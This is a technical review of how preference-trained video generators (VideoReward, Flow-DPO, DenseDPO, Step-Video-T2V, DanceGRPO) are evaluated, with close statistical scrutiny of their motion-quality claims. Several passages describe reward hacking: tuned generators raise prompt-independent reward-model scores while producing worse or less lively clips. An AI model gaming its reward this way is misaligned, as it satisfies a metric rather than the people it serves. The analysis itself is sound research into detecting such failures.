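VideoReward is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model. Its input is arranged so that the visual and motion scores depend only on the video, while the text-alignment score depends on both the video and the prompt. As a result, a poor match to the prompt doesn't lower the visual score, and a clip gets the same motion score however much movement the prompt asked for. Only the text-alignment score can reflect movement that is too small for the prompt, and its instructions mention the type, scale and direction of motion.

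The written instructions for the motion score are stricter than the annotators' guidelines, requiring a low score if the video "is largely static or has little movement". But VideoReward learned its scores from the annotators' choices, so the instructions don't guarantee that it gives static videos low scores. In the *DenseDPO* test, it still preferred a frozen copy in about a fifth of cases.

It is also limited in detecting temporal artefacts, because training used two frames per second, or about ten frames for a five-second clip. These are enough to show a missing arm or a slow change of colour, but not flicker that comes and goes between two sampled frames.

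Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward on 26,500 pairs of clips from recent generators, with labels collected by the same procedure as its training data. When people saw a difference in motion quality, VideoReward agreed with them in 74.7% of pairs, compared with 61.0% for VisionReward, 54.9% for LiFT-Critic and 51.1% for VideoScore. The shared labelling procedure probably favours VideoReward somewhat.

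The same test suggests that annotators saw no difference in motion quality in about 59% of pairs. With ties included, random scores and the three older reward models all reached 59.0% to 59.1% on motion quality, which is what a judge would get by calling every pair a tie if 59% of the pairs were ties. The corresponding figure for visual quality is about 47%, so annotators seem to have found it harder to choose a winner on motion than on appearance.

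### A penalty that fades with noise

The human choices affected the generator only through VideoReward. Liu and colleagues used VideoReward to relabel the training pairs, and the clip with the higher unweighted average of its three scores became the winner. A clip with worse motion can therefore win if its visual quality is high enough. VisionReward's rule for choosing pairs was meant to prevent this.

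In the DPO loss, β controls how strongly training restrains the generator from moving away from the base model. The earlier form of DPO for diffusion models uses errors in predicted noise, which Liu and colleagues had to convert into velocity errors. At noise level t, the two are related as follows:

squared noise error = (1 − t)² × squared velocity error

Putting this into the DPO loss turns the fixed β into one that shrinks as the noise grows:

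β(t) = β × (1 − t)²

| Noise level t | Strength of the restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% of β |
| 0.5 | 25% of β |
| 0.9 | 1% of β |

At t = 0.9, the tuned model's improvement on the winner relative to the loser must be 100 times as large as with a full-strength β to reach the same loss. Training can therefore keep moving the model away from the base model long after a full-strength β would have left little to gain from further change. The restraint is weakest in the steps that set a clip's layout and broad movement, where moving away from the base model can do the most damage.

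Liu and colleagues report severe reward hacking with the fading penalty, with clips receiving undeservedly high VideoReward scores for visual and motion quality. They suggest that the schedule concentrates training on high noise levels and trains the steps unevenly, although all steps share the same weights. They instead kept β constant at 500 and report no reward hacking with this version.

The fading penalty can't be the whole explanation for the reward hacking. With text alignment as the only reward, the fading penalty did worse than the constant one but produced no reward hacking. The hacking appeared when the reward included the visual and motion scores, which ignore the prompt. A generator can raise both scores by making attractive, smooth clips of something the user didn't ask for.

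The group reports that people saw a marked drop in quality while VideoReward's scores stayed high, and attributes this to the reward model being differentiable. That may apply to methods that follow the reward's gradient, but it doesn't explain the problem in Flow-DPO, which uses only VideoReward's choice of the better video in each pair. Faulty labels and too weak a constraint on fine-tuning are enough to cause the problem without a gradient.

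Even with a constant β, too much Flow-DPO training seriously damaged the videos while some scores improved. To prevent this, the researchers used LoRA, as InstructVideo did, instead of training the whole network.

### Win rates computed by VideoReward

Most of the published win rates come from the scoring program VideoReward, not from people. The base model and the tuned model each generate a clip for every prompt, and the win rate is how often VideoReward scores the tuned clip higher. The first three columns below use prompts from VideoGen-Eval, which other researchers assembled. The last column gives the VBench total on VBench's own prompts.

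| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on winning clips | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 82.31 |
| Reward-weighted training | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, fading penalty | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.41 |

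The version with severe reward hacking has the highest motion score, so a model can have a high VideoReward win rate and still produce bad clips. The training labels also came from VideoReward, which Liu and colleagues consider a reason to trust it as the evaluator. The win rate is a fair test of whether each method learned what it was trained on, but it is little evidence of whether viewers agree.

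These win rates also exaggerate small differences, because VideoReward never gives two clips exactly equal scores, so every comparison produces a winner. In the formula used to train it, two clips with equal scores have a 67% chance of a tie. If one clip scores half a point higher, it has a 25% chance of winning, an 11% chance of losing and a 64% chance of a tie, but the automatic count records a full win.

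The change on VBench is much smaller. The constant-penalty version raised the text-alignment part of the total from 78.46 to 80.26, but the quality part fell from 84.37 to 84.19. The preprint and its appendix don't break down the quality part, so they give no dynamic degree values for either model. Motion could have decreased or increased slightly without changing the total much.

Flow-DPO doesn't consistently beat the simpler methods on motion quality, even when VideoReward scores the videos. The group wrote a harder set of prompts, TA-Hard, with two subjects and unusual actions, such as a talking apple and a singing banana hosting a talent show. Flow-DPO's motion win rate on TA-Hard was 71.4%, below supervised fine-tuning (76.1%) and reward-weighted training (78.9%). The percentages are consistent with a set of only about 71 prompts, so the differences could be due to chance.

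### The judgement of people

Annotators compared the constant-penalty version with the base model on 400 VideoGen-Eval prompts and on TA-Hard. Both models used the same random seeds, which removes some accidental differences between the clips. Two annotators judged each sample, and a third settled disagreements.

Liu and colleagues report that the tuned model did better on both sets of prompts. They give the percentages only in charts, and they don't say in the text of the preprint what these annotators were asked or how ties were counted. Human evaluators did not compare Flow-DPO with supervised fine-tuning or reward-weighted training, so the claim that it outperforms those methods is based entirely on automatic scores.

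The main study is large enough to detect a moderate preference. Each prompt gets one final verdict, so there is no need to correct for repeated ratings. Without ties, the tuned model needs 220 wins out of 400, or 55%, for the 95% interval to stay above 50%. With ties, a lead of ten percentage points over the base model is enough, however many there are. On TA-Hard, the tuned model would need about 44 wins out of 71, or 62%.

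A separate result for motion would need more careful interpretation. If 59% of the 400 prompts ended in a tie, as the reward-model benchmark suggests they might, only 164 would have a winner, and the tuned model would have to win at least 95 of those. A chart that leaves out ties could then show a 58% win rate on motion even though viewers preferred the tuned model's movement on fewer than a quarter of the prompts.

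### Trade-offs that separate scores reveal

Liu and colleagues also tried reward guidance, which steers the base model while it generates a clip and leaves its weights alone. A small reward model, trained on noisy compressed video, supplies a gradient at each denoising step, and the user decides how much each dimension counts. VideoReward then compared the results with the base model's clips:

| Weights for visual quality, motion and text | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
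|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% |

Averaging the three win rates would put the first setting ahead, 69% to 64%, even though its clips match the prompt less well about three times out of four. The separate scores make this obvious. Separate scores, or separate questions to viewers, would also show when a model had gained in visual quality but lost in motion quality.

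Judgements of motion quality are less useful when the amount of motion falls. One prompt in the slides by Liu and colleagues describes a woman who walks to a bed and lies down on it. Suppose the base model shows her doing this at a normal pace, but her hand briefly merges with the blanket, while the tuned model shows her standing by the bed and slowly turning her head. The tuned model's clip may well win on motion quality because she moves cleanly and the scene isn't still. Raters would catch the failure when judging text alignment, because she never lies down.

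Now suppose the tuned model shows her taking one slow step and sinking gently onto the bed. The clip shows the requested action, the picture is clean and nothing deforms, so it can win on all three questions with much less movement than the base model's version. Viewers may be right to prefer it, but their answers wouldn't show that movement had decreased unless a fourth question asked how much movement each clip contains.

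### Verdict

There is too little information to tell whether Flow-DPO's gain passes the checks. The study's 400 prompts are enough to rule out chance if the lead is at least ten points, and using the same random seeds for both models makes the comparison fairer. But the preprint reports no measure of the amount of motion for either model. Its definition of motion quality combines temporal artefacts with several other things, and VBench's quality score fell slightly. Dynamic degree scores for both models on the same 400 prompts, along with separate answers about flicker and the amount of movement, would probably settle the question.

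## DenseDPO: asking viewers about the amount of motion

In *DenseDPO*, released in June 2025 and published at NeurIPS later that year, Wu and colleagues at Snap Research asked viewers which clip contained more movement, a question missing from most earlier studies. They also suggested that preference training might reduce the motion in a generator's clips because people choosing between two generated clips tend to pick the one with fewer faults, which is usually the slower one.

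### How faults become a bias towards slow clips

Video generators render slow movement more cleanly than fast movement. When a model generates two clips from independent noise, one may be clean but nearly still, while the other shows the requested action with a distorted limb or some flicker. An annotator who has to choose between them will often pick the nearly still clip.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose slow clips are faulty 20% of the time and fast clips 60% of the time. Raters pick the faultless clip if there is only one, and otherwise toss a coin. When a slow clip meets a fast one, there are four possibilities:

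| Slow clip | Fast clip | Share of mixed pairs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Faulty | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | Slow |
| Faulty | Clean | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | Fast |
| Clean | Clean | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | Coin toss |
| Faulty | Faulty | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | Coin toss |

The slow clip wins 48% of the pairs outright and half of the 44% decided by a coin toss, for a total of 70%, even though nobody in the example prefers slow movement. Under this rule, the slow clip's win rate is always 50% plus half the difference between the two fault rates, so the bias would disappear if the generator produced fast movement with as few faults as slow movement.

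Letting raters declare ties skews the training data further toward slow clips. DPO requires a winner in each pair, so developers discard the ties. Of every 100 pairs, 56 remain, and the slow clip wins 48 of them, or 86%. If half of all the clips are slow, slow clips make up two thirds of the winners in the final dataset and a quarter of the losers.

A generator can fit such data by learning to draw fast movement without faults, which is hard, or by producing clips with less motion. If it switched entirely to slow clips, its share of faulty clips would fall from 40% to 20% without it getting any better at drawing a dancer's legs.

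Wu and colleagues compare this with language models, where annotators tend to favour longer answers. The June 2025 preprint and its appendix don't report how often the slower clip won among the labelled pairs, which would be the most direct test for video. The published paper cites reported falls in motion for VisionReward and VideoDPO, but neither is strong support. The VisionReward result seems to concern only camera motion, and the VideoDPO result probably compares scores from different measurements. VideoDPO's labels also came from automatic scores, not from annotators. The group's own experiment is better evidence, because they changed how they made the pairs and kept the rest of the procedure largely the same.

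### Ordinary DPO on 30,000 pairs

DenseDPO started with about 55,000 real videos with captions. GPT-4o, instructed to exclude slow-motion footage, kept the captions that described demanding movement, such as a figure skater's leap or a spinning kick. For each of 30,000 of these captions, the base model generated two five-second clips from independent noise.

Two annotators compared each pair and chose the better clip or a tie, considering text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency. A reviewer corrected mistakes. The criteria did not include the amount of motion. A clip without the requested action could still lose on text alignment, but a clip that showed the action slowly would not be penalized for it.

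About two thirds of the pairs ended in a tie, which left roughly 10,000 for training. Wu and colleagues attribute the many ties to each verdict combining several factors, some of which conflict. They then trained the model for 1,000 steps with the constant-penalty version of Flow-DPO, updating only a small set of added weights.

### Pairs with matched motion

To remove the link between speed and faults, the group made both clips in a pair from the same real video:

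starting point = (1 − η) × real clip + η × noise

η sets how much of the real clip is lost. The two clips in a pair share the same η, drawn between 0.65 and 0.8, but receive different noise. The base model denoises them from that point, skipping the first 20% to 35% of the process, the part that largely determines layout and broad movement. The two clips therefore show nearly the same action and differ in details such as hands and faces. InstructVideo also started from partly noised real clips, mainly to save computation. DenseDPO does it to hold the movement constant while people compare everything else.

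In the invented example, every pair would now contain two slow clips or two fast ones. Raters could still pick the cleaner clip, but their choices would no longer favour slowness. The real footage also helps the model produce fast clips with fewer faults.

Both clips in a pair need the same η. When the group tried different values, people usually preferred the clip that kept more of the real video. Training on these pairs lowered the loss quickly but didn't improve the generated videos. The group suspects that the model learned to recognise a statistical difference between the two kinds of clip instead of what people liked about them.

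Wu and colleagues call DPO on these matched pairs StructuralDPO. StructuralDPO used the same 30,000 captions and annotation process as ordinary DPO, and again about 10,000 pairs had a winner. Any difference between the two tuned models should therefore come mostly from how the pairs were made.

Matching leaves fewer differences between the two clips to learn from. The appendix describes a second problem. DPO pushes the model towards the winner and away from the loser, including the good parts of the loser. The group argues that even when both clips show the same sky, the push away from the loser's sky outweighs the push towards the winner's, because a fault in one part of a picture also raises the model's error in the parts around it.

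They tested the argument on 5,195 photographs by blurring a central patch covering 6.25% of each one. The open image generator Flux made larger errors outside the patch when the patch was blurred, and the gap widened as the blur got stronger. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the test used still images with artificial faults and involved no DPO training, so it doesn't show how much of StructuralDPO's weakness comes from this cause.

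### One label per second

DenseDPO keeps the matched pairs but replaces the single verdict with a label for each second. This is possible because each second of one clip shows the same moment as the corresponding second of the other.

Suppose two clips both show a cartwheel. In clip A, a hand deforms during second 2, and in clip B, a foot vanishes during second 4. An annotator who judges the whole clips may reasonably call a tie, which removes the pair from training. An annotator who labels each second can prefer clip B in second 2 and clip A in second 4. The DPO loss then applies to those two segments separately and ignores the other three, which are ties.

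More than 80% of the matched pairs had a winner in at least one segment, while about a third of the pairs labelled as a whole had a winner. The invented fault rates give a similar result. If a fast clip is faulty 60% of the time and each of its five seconds is equally likely to contain a fault, the rate per second is about 17%. Two such clips then differ in at least one second in about 80% of pairs, but only 48% of pairs have exactly one faultless clip. The close match to the real figure is partly luck, since real faults often last more than a second.

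The group labelled 10,000 pairs in this way and reports that DenseDPO matched ordinary DPO with a third of the labelled data. The data contains a third as many videos, but each pair has five labels, for a total of up to 50,000 judgements. The group says annotation took about as long as labelling the 30,000 whole pairs, so DenseDPO reduces video generation more than annotation time.

The DenseDPO paper also tests whether segment labels help because annotators judge short segments more carefully. It combines the segment labels into one majority verdict per clip and trains StructuralDPO on those verdicts. The scores hardly change from those of the original StructuralDPO, which suggests that the benefit comes from training on information about when the faults occur.

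### Motion before and after tuning

Both sets of test prompts emphasise movement. VideoJAM-bench has 128 prompts about human actions and physical events that are hard to animate. The group assembled MotionBench, with 419 prompts, by having GPT-4o select dynamic actions from existing collections. These are the dynamic degree scores from VBench and from VisionReward:

| Model | VideoJAM-bench, VBench | VideoJAM-bench, VisionReward | MotionBench, VBench | MotionBench, VisionReward |
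|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.16 | 0.680 | 83.69 | 0.840 |
| Further training on real videos | 83.25 | 0.675 | 84.93 | 0.845 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.25 | 0.535 | 72.55 | 0.709 |
| StructuralDPO | 84.69 | 0.652 | 79.95 | 0.839 |
| DenseDPO | 85.38 | 0.680 | 84.73 | 0.858 |

Ordinary DPO lowered all four motion scores. Every other automatic score that the group reports for it rose on both sets of prompts. On MotionBench, for example:

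| Score | Base model | Ordinary DPO | DenseDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBench motion smoothness | 93.56 | 97.43 | 97.33 |
| VBench subject consistency | 88.23 | 91.45 | 91.60 |
| VisionReward text alignment | 0.261 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| VisionReward visual quality | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.179 |
| VisionReward temporal consistency | 0.154 | 0.239 | 0.232 |

Under ordinary DPO, the text-alignment score rose while motion fell, so checking whether clips matched their prompts would not have revealed the loss of motion. A paper that left out dynamic degree could have presented ordinary DPO as an improvement in every respect.

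The 11-point fall on MotionBench is too large to be chance. VBench used five clips per prompt, and even if those five count as one observation, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 6 to 17 points. The 3.9-point fall on VideoJAM-bench is less certain, because its interval includes zero even if all 640 clips are independent. VisionReward's scores also fall on both sets of prompts, but DenseDPO gives no margins of error for them.

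With VisionReward's published weights, the score for the dynamics dimension can't exceed 0.164 and depends only on the camera. Scores such as 0.680 must come from another calculation, which may include object motion. They are useful for comparing the five models with one another, but they can't be compared with the scores that Xu and colleagues published for CogVideoX.

StructuralDPO's results support the motion-bias explanation, since changing the pairs restored most of the lost motion. But StructuralDPO also improved the other scores less than ordinary DPO did, so it may have kept its motion partly because training changed the model less overall. DenseDPO largely removes that doubt, because it matched ordinary DPO's gains on those scores and still kept the base model's motion. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 55,000 real videos barely changed the motion scores, so exposure to lively footage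 alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the DPO models.

Tests with wrong labels suggest the same thing. Reversing 40% of DenseDPO's segment labels lowered VisionReward's score for visual quality on VideoJAM-bench from 0.376 to 0.250, but lowered VBench's dynamic degree only from 85.38 to 84.27, close to the base model's score. If both clips in a pair move equally, a wrong label can train the model to draw worse hands but has little effect on how fast things move.

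DenseDPO scores about one point higher than the base model on VBench's dynamic degree on each set, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's claim that DenseDPO "greatly improves motion generation over vanilla DPO" compares it with a model that produced less motion than the base model. On the automatic evidence alone, DenseDPO preserved the amount of motion but did not increase it.

### Four questions to viewers

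The human study used all 128 prompts from VideoJAM-bench. Viewers saw clips from two models and gave separate preferences for text alignment, visual quality, temporal consistency and dynamic degree, which is the amount of motion. The first three criteria had also guided the annotators who labelled the training pairs. Adding dynamic degree meant the study could detect a change in motion that the training labels were not meant to reward.

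The preprint shows the results of four comparisons in charts and describes them as follows:

| Comparison | Dynamic degree | The other three questions |
|---|---|---|
| DenseDPO and ordinary DPO | DenseDPO clearly ahead | About equal |
| DenseDPO and StructuralDPO | DenseDPO ahead | DenseDPO ahead |
| StructuralDPO and ordinary DPO | StructuralDPO ahead | Ordinary DPO ahead |
| DenseDPO and the base model | DenseDPO ahead | DenseDPO ahead |

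The first row is the most informative about motion. Viewers found the two models about equally good on picture quality, match to the prompt and consistency, but saw more movement in DenseDPO's clips. If they had been asked only the first three questions, the results would have shown no difference between the models.

Only the last row bears on DenseDPO's gain from tuning. Viewers preferred its clips on temporal consistency and also thought they moved more. A model can win on consistency by making clips with less motion, but it then loses on dynamic degree. Winning on both is good evidence that DenseDPO removed faults without reducing movement.

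DenseDPO and the base model have almost the same dynamic degree on VBench, which is in some tension with the viewers' ratings. VBench counts the clips whose motion exceeds a threshold, so it would miss a dancer who already moved enough to pass it and now moves further. Viewers may also rate cleaner movement as livelier, because it is hard to tell how far a dancer moved if her arm dissolves halfway through a turn. This confusion is less likely to affect the comparison with ordinary DPO, because viewers rated the two models about equally on the other questions.

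The June 2025 preprint and its appendix do not state how many people took part, how many judged each pair, how the study counted ties or how it worded the questions. If each prompt gives one verdict and there are no ties, a model again needs to win at least 58.6% of the 128 comparisons to rule out chance. With any number of ties, a lead of about 17 percentage points over the other model is enough. The preprint calls DenseDPO's lead over ordinary DPO in dynamic degree significant but does not name a test.

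The "about equal" result is also imprecise with this many prompts. A result of exactly 50% would have an interval from 41% to 59%, so DenseDPO could still be somewhat worse or better than ordinary DPO on visual quality.

### The comparison that viewers did not make

None of the preprint's four comparisons sets ordinary DPO against the base model, so the evidence that ordinary DPO reduced motion below the base model's level comes from automatic scores. Viewers confirmed that its clips moved less than those of the two models trained on matched pairs, but not that they moved less than the base model's. DenseDPO could lead both the base model and ordinary DPO on movement regardless of which of those two moved more.

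Readers can roughly estimate how often the base model would beat ordinary DPO on amount of motion by combining two of the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. In an invented example without ties, viewers choose DenseDPO for movement over ordinary DPO in 75% of cases and over the base model in 60%. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and dividing the first by the second gives 2 to 1, so the base model would beat ordinary DPO in about 67% of cases. If the two win rates were equal, the estimate would be 50%, or no loss of motion. The estimate combines the errors of both comparisons, so with 128 prompts it would be a poor substitute for asking viewers directly.

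Without that comparison, the study also can't show whether people would have accepted the loss of motion. Ordinary DPO fixed many deformed limbs, and some viewers may prefer a slow, correct dancer to a fast one with an extra arm. Others may find that the slow clip no longer shows the dance they asked for. The answers to the four questions don't settle this either, because none of the questions asked for an overall preference.

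On their project page, Wu and colleagues show clips from the base model, ordinary DPO and DenseDPO side by side for 16 prompts, including a man exercising with battle ropes and a giraffe on a tightrope. In the paper's example of a popping dancer, the base model deforms the limbs, ordinary DPO fixes them but leaves the dancer almost still, and DenseDPO gets both the limbs and the movement right. These examples make the lack of movement easy to see, but they were chosen to illustrate it and can't show how often it occurs.

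### Reward models and frozen clips

If people's overall choices favour slow clips, a reward model trained on those choices may learn the same bias. In the frozen-clip test, Wu and colleagues looked for this bias in VisionReward and VideoReward. They took the 10,000 clips, each 121 frames long, from ordinary DPO's training data. These are the shares of cases in which a copy that repeated one frame beat the original:

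| Repeated frame | VisionReward | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first) | 70.63% | 20.33% |
| 24 | 68.28% | 17.76% |
| 48 | 69.84% | 17.72% |
| 96 | 69.06% | 17.91% |

The choice of frame makes little difference. VisionReward's result is surprising because the prompts specified vigorous movement and VisionReward gives its largest weights to matching the prompt.

The group attributes the difference to how the two models combine their scores. VisionReward learned its weights from people's overall choices, and the group believes the weights picked up the motion bias in those choices. VideoReward takes a plain average of its three dimensions. This can only be part of the explanation, because a plain average would still favour frozen clips if the separate scores did. VideoReward's annotators had also been told to mark down still scenes when judging motion quality. Either way, it is sensible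 to recommend that developers collect and predict separate scores and decide openly how much each should count.

No people judged the frozen copies, so the test shows a weakness in VisionReward rather than a human preference for still video. Most viewers would immediately notice a frozen video. A modest slowdown is much harder to notice, and preference training is more likely to produce one than to freeze a video.

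A related test measured how well automatic judges predict the human labels on matched pairs, leaving out ties. It included o3, a general model from OpenAI that can read images:

| Judge | One-second segments | Five-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 61.23% | 51.23% |
| LiFT-Critic | 65.03% | 55.45% |
| VideoReward | 71.89% | 59.65% |
| VisionReward | 72.45% | 62.11% |
| o3, shown the whole clip | 70.03% | 53.45% |
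| o3, one second at a time | 70.03% | 70.59% |

On whole clips, LiFT-Critic did little better than chance, far below the 93.6% it reached on its own test labels. Matched pairs are hard to judge because the clips differ only in details, so these judges may do better on ordinary pairs. Still, the low scores show that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of pair it receives.

The group also trained DenseDPO on o3's labels for one-second segments. On VideoJAM-bench, this version's VisionReward scores were close to those of the version trained on human labels, at 0.672 against 0.680 for dynamic degree and 0.368 against 0.376 for visual quality. It used about 5.5 times as many videos, and the preprint reports no human study of it. The group instructed o3 to choose the clip with fewer visual faults, the same rule that produces the bias in the invented example. The rule does little harm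 on matched pairs, because neither clip can win by being slower.

### Motion-heavy prompts and an in-house model

The prompts probably make the bias look larger than it would be in everyday use. Its strength depends on how many more faults fast clips have than slow ones, and these prompts describe the movements that are hardest to generate. For a prompt about a candle on a table, both clips would be slow, so ordinary DPO would reduce motion very little. The results are therefore good evidence about dancing, sport and similar subjects, but weaker evidence about the average request. DenseDPO's training captions also went through the same kind of GPT-4o screening as MotionBench, so its gains may be smaller on subjects that the screening left out.

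All the video models in the study come from one base model, which Snap developed. A generator that draws fast movement more reliably would have a smaller difference in fault rates, and ordinary DPO might then reduce its motion less. The group reports that tuning the whole network led to unstable training and reward hacking, so it trained only the added weights and stopped early. Longer training could change the balance between fewer faults and less movement, but viewers judged only one version of each model.

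### Verdict

DenseDPO's gain over its base model passes the checks if its win rates on 128 prompts are at least 58.6% without ties, or if its lead is about 17 points when ties count. Viewers preferred its clips for visual quality, match to the prompt and consistency, and saw more movement in them. The automatic scores also show no drop in motion and better consistency. The result applies to motion-heavy prompts and one in-house model, and an overall preference question would have made it easier to compare the result with other studies.

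Viewers did not compare ordinary DPO with the base model, so it is unknown whether they would consider it an improvement. Ordinary DPO's automatic scores show a clear loss of motion on MotionBench and a probable one on VideoJAM-bench, so even if viewers preferred it, that preference would have to be weighed against the lost motion.

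## DanceGRPO and developers' reports: human evaluation in larger systems

Several developers, including StepFun, added preference training or reinforcement learning to large video generators in 2025. They often had people compare the finished model with rival products. StepFun also had people compare its generator with an earlier version, as did Xue and colleagues in their work on DanceGRPO, and this is the comparison that bears on reward fine-tuning. StepFun's test, published in *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), compared ordinary DPO with the base model, which viewers in the later DenseDPO study did not do.

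### Human labels at StepFun

Step-Video-T2V has 30 billion parameters and generates clips of up to 204 frames at 544 × 992 pixels. StepFun pre-trained it, fine-tuned it on selected videos, and then trained it with DPO on human preferences. Some prompts came from the training data, and annotators wrote others to resemble real users' requests. The model generated several clips per prompt from different random seeds, and annotators rated them by preference. Clips from different seeds can differ in speed as well as in faults, so these ratings could have been affected by the bias towards slow clips that Wu and colleagues later described.

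StepFun also lowered β, the factor in the DPO loss that multiplies the comparison with the base model. An earlier version of DPO for diffusion models set β to 5,000. The size of each update grows with β, so training at that setting needs an extremely low learning rate to stay stable. With a lower β, StepFun raised the learning rate, and training converged much faster. A lower β also lets the tuned model move further from the base model, which is a reason to check what else changed in its output.

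The improvement levelled off once the model could easily distinguish preferred clips from rejected ones. StepFun suspects that the pairs were outdated, because earlier versions of the model had generated them and later versions rarely produced the same distortions. It proposes using a reward model that scores newly generated clips during training and is periodically updated with new human labels.

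### A score of 55% on 300 prompts

For the human test, StepFun generated clips for 300 prompts using the model with and without DPO, with the same starting noise for both. Three annotators judged each pair and could answer "no preference", which gave each model half a point. The DPO version scored 55% and the baseline 45%.

Whether chance could explain this lead depends on how far the three annotators agreed. If there were no ties, the 95% intervals would be:

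| Agreement between annotators | Equivalent independent comparisons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 49.4–60.6% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 562 | 50.9–59.1% |
| None beyond chance | 900 | 51.7–58.3% |

Only the first interval includes 50%, and ties would narrow it, because a tie counts as half a point and half points vary less than wins and losses. If at least 21% of the answers were "no preference", that interval would also lie entirely above 50%. In StepFun's comparison with the open model HunyuanVideo, 29% of the votes were ties, and two versions of one model with the same starting noise should be harder to tell apart than two different models. The gain is therefore probably real but small.

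In StepFun's DPO test, annotators gave one overall preference. StepFun says that DPO reduces artefacts and makes videos smoother, and supports this with example frames. When comparing its model with rivals, it had annotators score each clip from one to five on following the prompt, smoothness of motion, physical plausibility and aesthetic appeal. Scoring the two versions of its own model in the same way would have tested the claim about artefacts. It would not have covered the amount of motion, and the DPO test doesn't include dynamic degree either.

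### What a product ranking measures

A before-and-after test changes one thing, the reward training, and keeps the rest of the generator the same. A product ranking compares systems that also differ in size, training data, resolution and other stages of training. StepFun ran both, so its figures illustrate the difference well. The first score below is StepFun's own, and the others follow from its published votes, with each tie counted as half a win:

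| Step-Video-T2V compared with | Its score | Differences other than DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Its own version without DPO | 55% | None intended |
| HunyuanVideo | 56% | Longer clips, stronger video compression |
| T2VTopA | 41% | Rival has higher resolution |
| T2VTopB | 52% | Rival has much higher resolution |
| Runway Gen-3 Alpha | 65% | Rival received translated prompts |

T2VTopA and T2VTopB are StepFun's names for two leading Chinese commercial systems. Step-Video-T2V had the same DPO training in every comparison, but it beat three rivals and lost to T2VTopA. StepFun attributes T2VTopA's lead mainly to its sharper picture, better captions and better-labelled training data.

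DPO appears to have little effect on the ranking. If its gain carried over to other opponents and prompts, a rough calculation with the Bradley–Terry formula suggests that removing it would lower the model's score against HunyuanVideo from 56% to 51%, and its score against T2VTopA from 41% to 37%. The model would still narrowly beat HunyuanVideo and clearly lose to T2VTopA.

On a separate set of prompts, Step-Video-T2V performed about as well as Meta's Movie Gen Video, with 485 wins, 315 ties and 489 losses. Movie Gen Video had trained on 73.8 million clips at high resolution, compared with 27.3 million for StepFun's model. Annotators told StepFun that resolution often decided their choice. A better reward would be unlikely to make up for a difference in resolution, which might also hide the effect of a worse reward.

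*Seedance 1.0* (2025) reports that ByteDance's generator ranked first on a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, with a rating of 1314 after 6,337 appearances. Google's Veo 3 Preview was second at 1253. Under the usual Elo formula, Seedance would be expected to win about 59% of direct comparisons between the two, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance, given the published margins of error of 12 and 9 points. But the two companies built their models separately, so the lead can't be credited to Seedance's reward training. ByteDance also ran internal evaluations that used absolute scores and comparisons rated good, same or bad.

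The same caution applies to the claim in *Seaweed-7B* (2025) that a model with 7 billion parameters matches or exceeds larger ones. Such rankings were still prominent when *SkyReels-V4* (2026) claimed leading leaderboard results and higher human ratings than commercial systems.

### DanceGRPO's reward leaves out the prompt

Xue and colleagues used GRPO to tune HunyuanVideo for text-to-video generation and SkyReels-I2V for animating still images. They first tried VideoScore, which gave unstable rewards, and VisionReward, which was inaccurate on individual dimensions. They then settled on VideoReward, which they call VideoAlign, but dropped its text-alignment score because it was too unstable. They trained HunyuanVideo on the visual quality and motion quality scores.

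The training program calculates GRPO's advantage for each score separately and adds the two:

advantage = (visual − mean visual) / SD of visual + (motion − mean motion) / SD of motion

Dividing each score by its standard deviation keeps the one with the wider range from dominating, but a clip with poor motion can still count as a success. For example, a clip 1.5 standard deviations above the group mean on visual quality and 0.5 below it on motion has a total advantage of +1, so training makes clips like it more likely.

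Neither remaining score depends on the prompt, and reward hacking appeared in the Flow-DPO experiments when the reward included them. Xue and colleagues also left out GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the base model, after finding that it made little difference. To make training more stable, they increased the number of frames per second that VideoReward processes, which may also help it detect brief flicker.

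The automatic scores rose a great deal:

| VideoReward score for HunyuanVideo | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 4.51 | 7.03 | 2.52 | 56% |
| Motion quality | 1.37 | 3.85 | 2.48 | 181% |

The motion and appearance scores rose by almost the same number of points, although the percentage gain for motion is three times as large. The percentages depend on VideoReward's zero point, which is arbitrary because the model was trained on comparisons in which only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 10 to every motion score would reduce the 181% gain to 22% without changing any of the model's predictions. Training also optimised these two scores directly, so their rise is little evidence of what viewers would prefer.

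The reward for SkyReels-I2V was motion quality alone, because the input image largely determines the clip's appearance and content. The motion quality score rose by 91%, but this percentage has the same flaw.

### Artists judge video as well as images

The human study used 200 prompts for HunyuanVideo, 200 prompts with reference images for SkyReels-I2V, and 240 prompts for the image generator Flux. Xue and colleagues wrote or collected the prompts in-house and report that "human artists consistently prefer" the tuned outputs for all three models.

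The win shares appear only in a chart. The May 2025 preprint and its appendix don't state how many artists took part, what they were asked or how ties were counted. If each prompt received one verdict and there were no ties, a tuned video model would need to win 114 of 200 comparisons, or 57%, for the 95% confidence interval of its win share to lie entirely above 50%. If there were ties, a lead of 14 percentage points would be enough.

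The image-to-video result is the more informative of the two about motion. The clips before and after tuning start from the same picture, and the reward covered only motion, so a preference is less likely to come from a better-looking scene. An artist may still prefer a clip because it moves less and therefore shows fewer faults. VideoReward's motion score offers limited protection against this, because its annotation guidelines required only a minimum of movement. The preprint reports no dynamic degree for either video model, before or after tuning.

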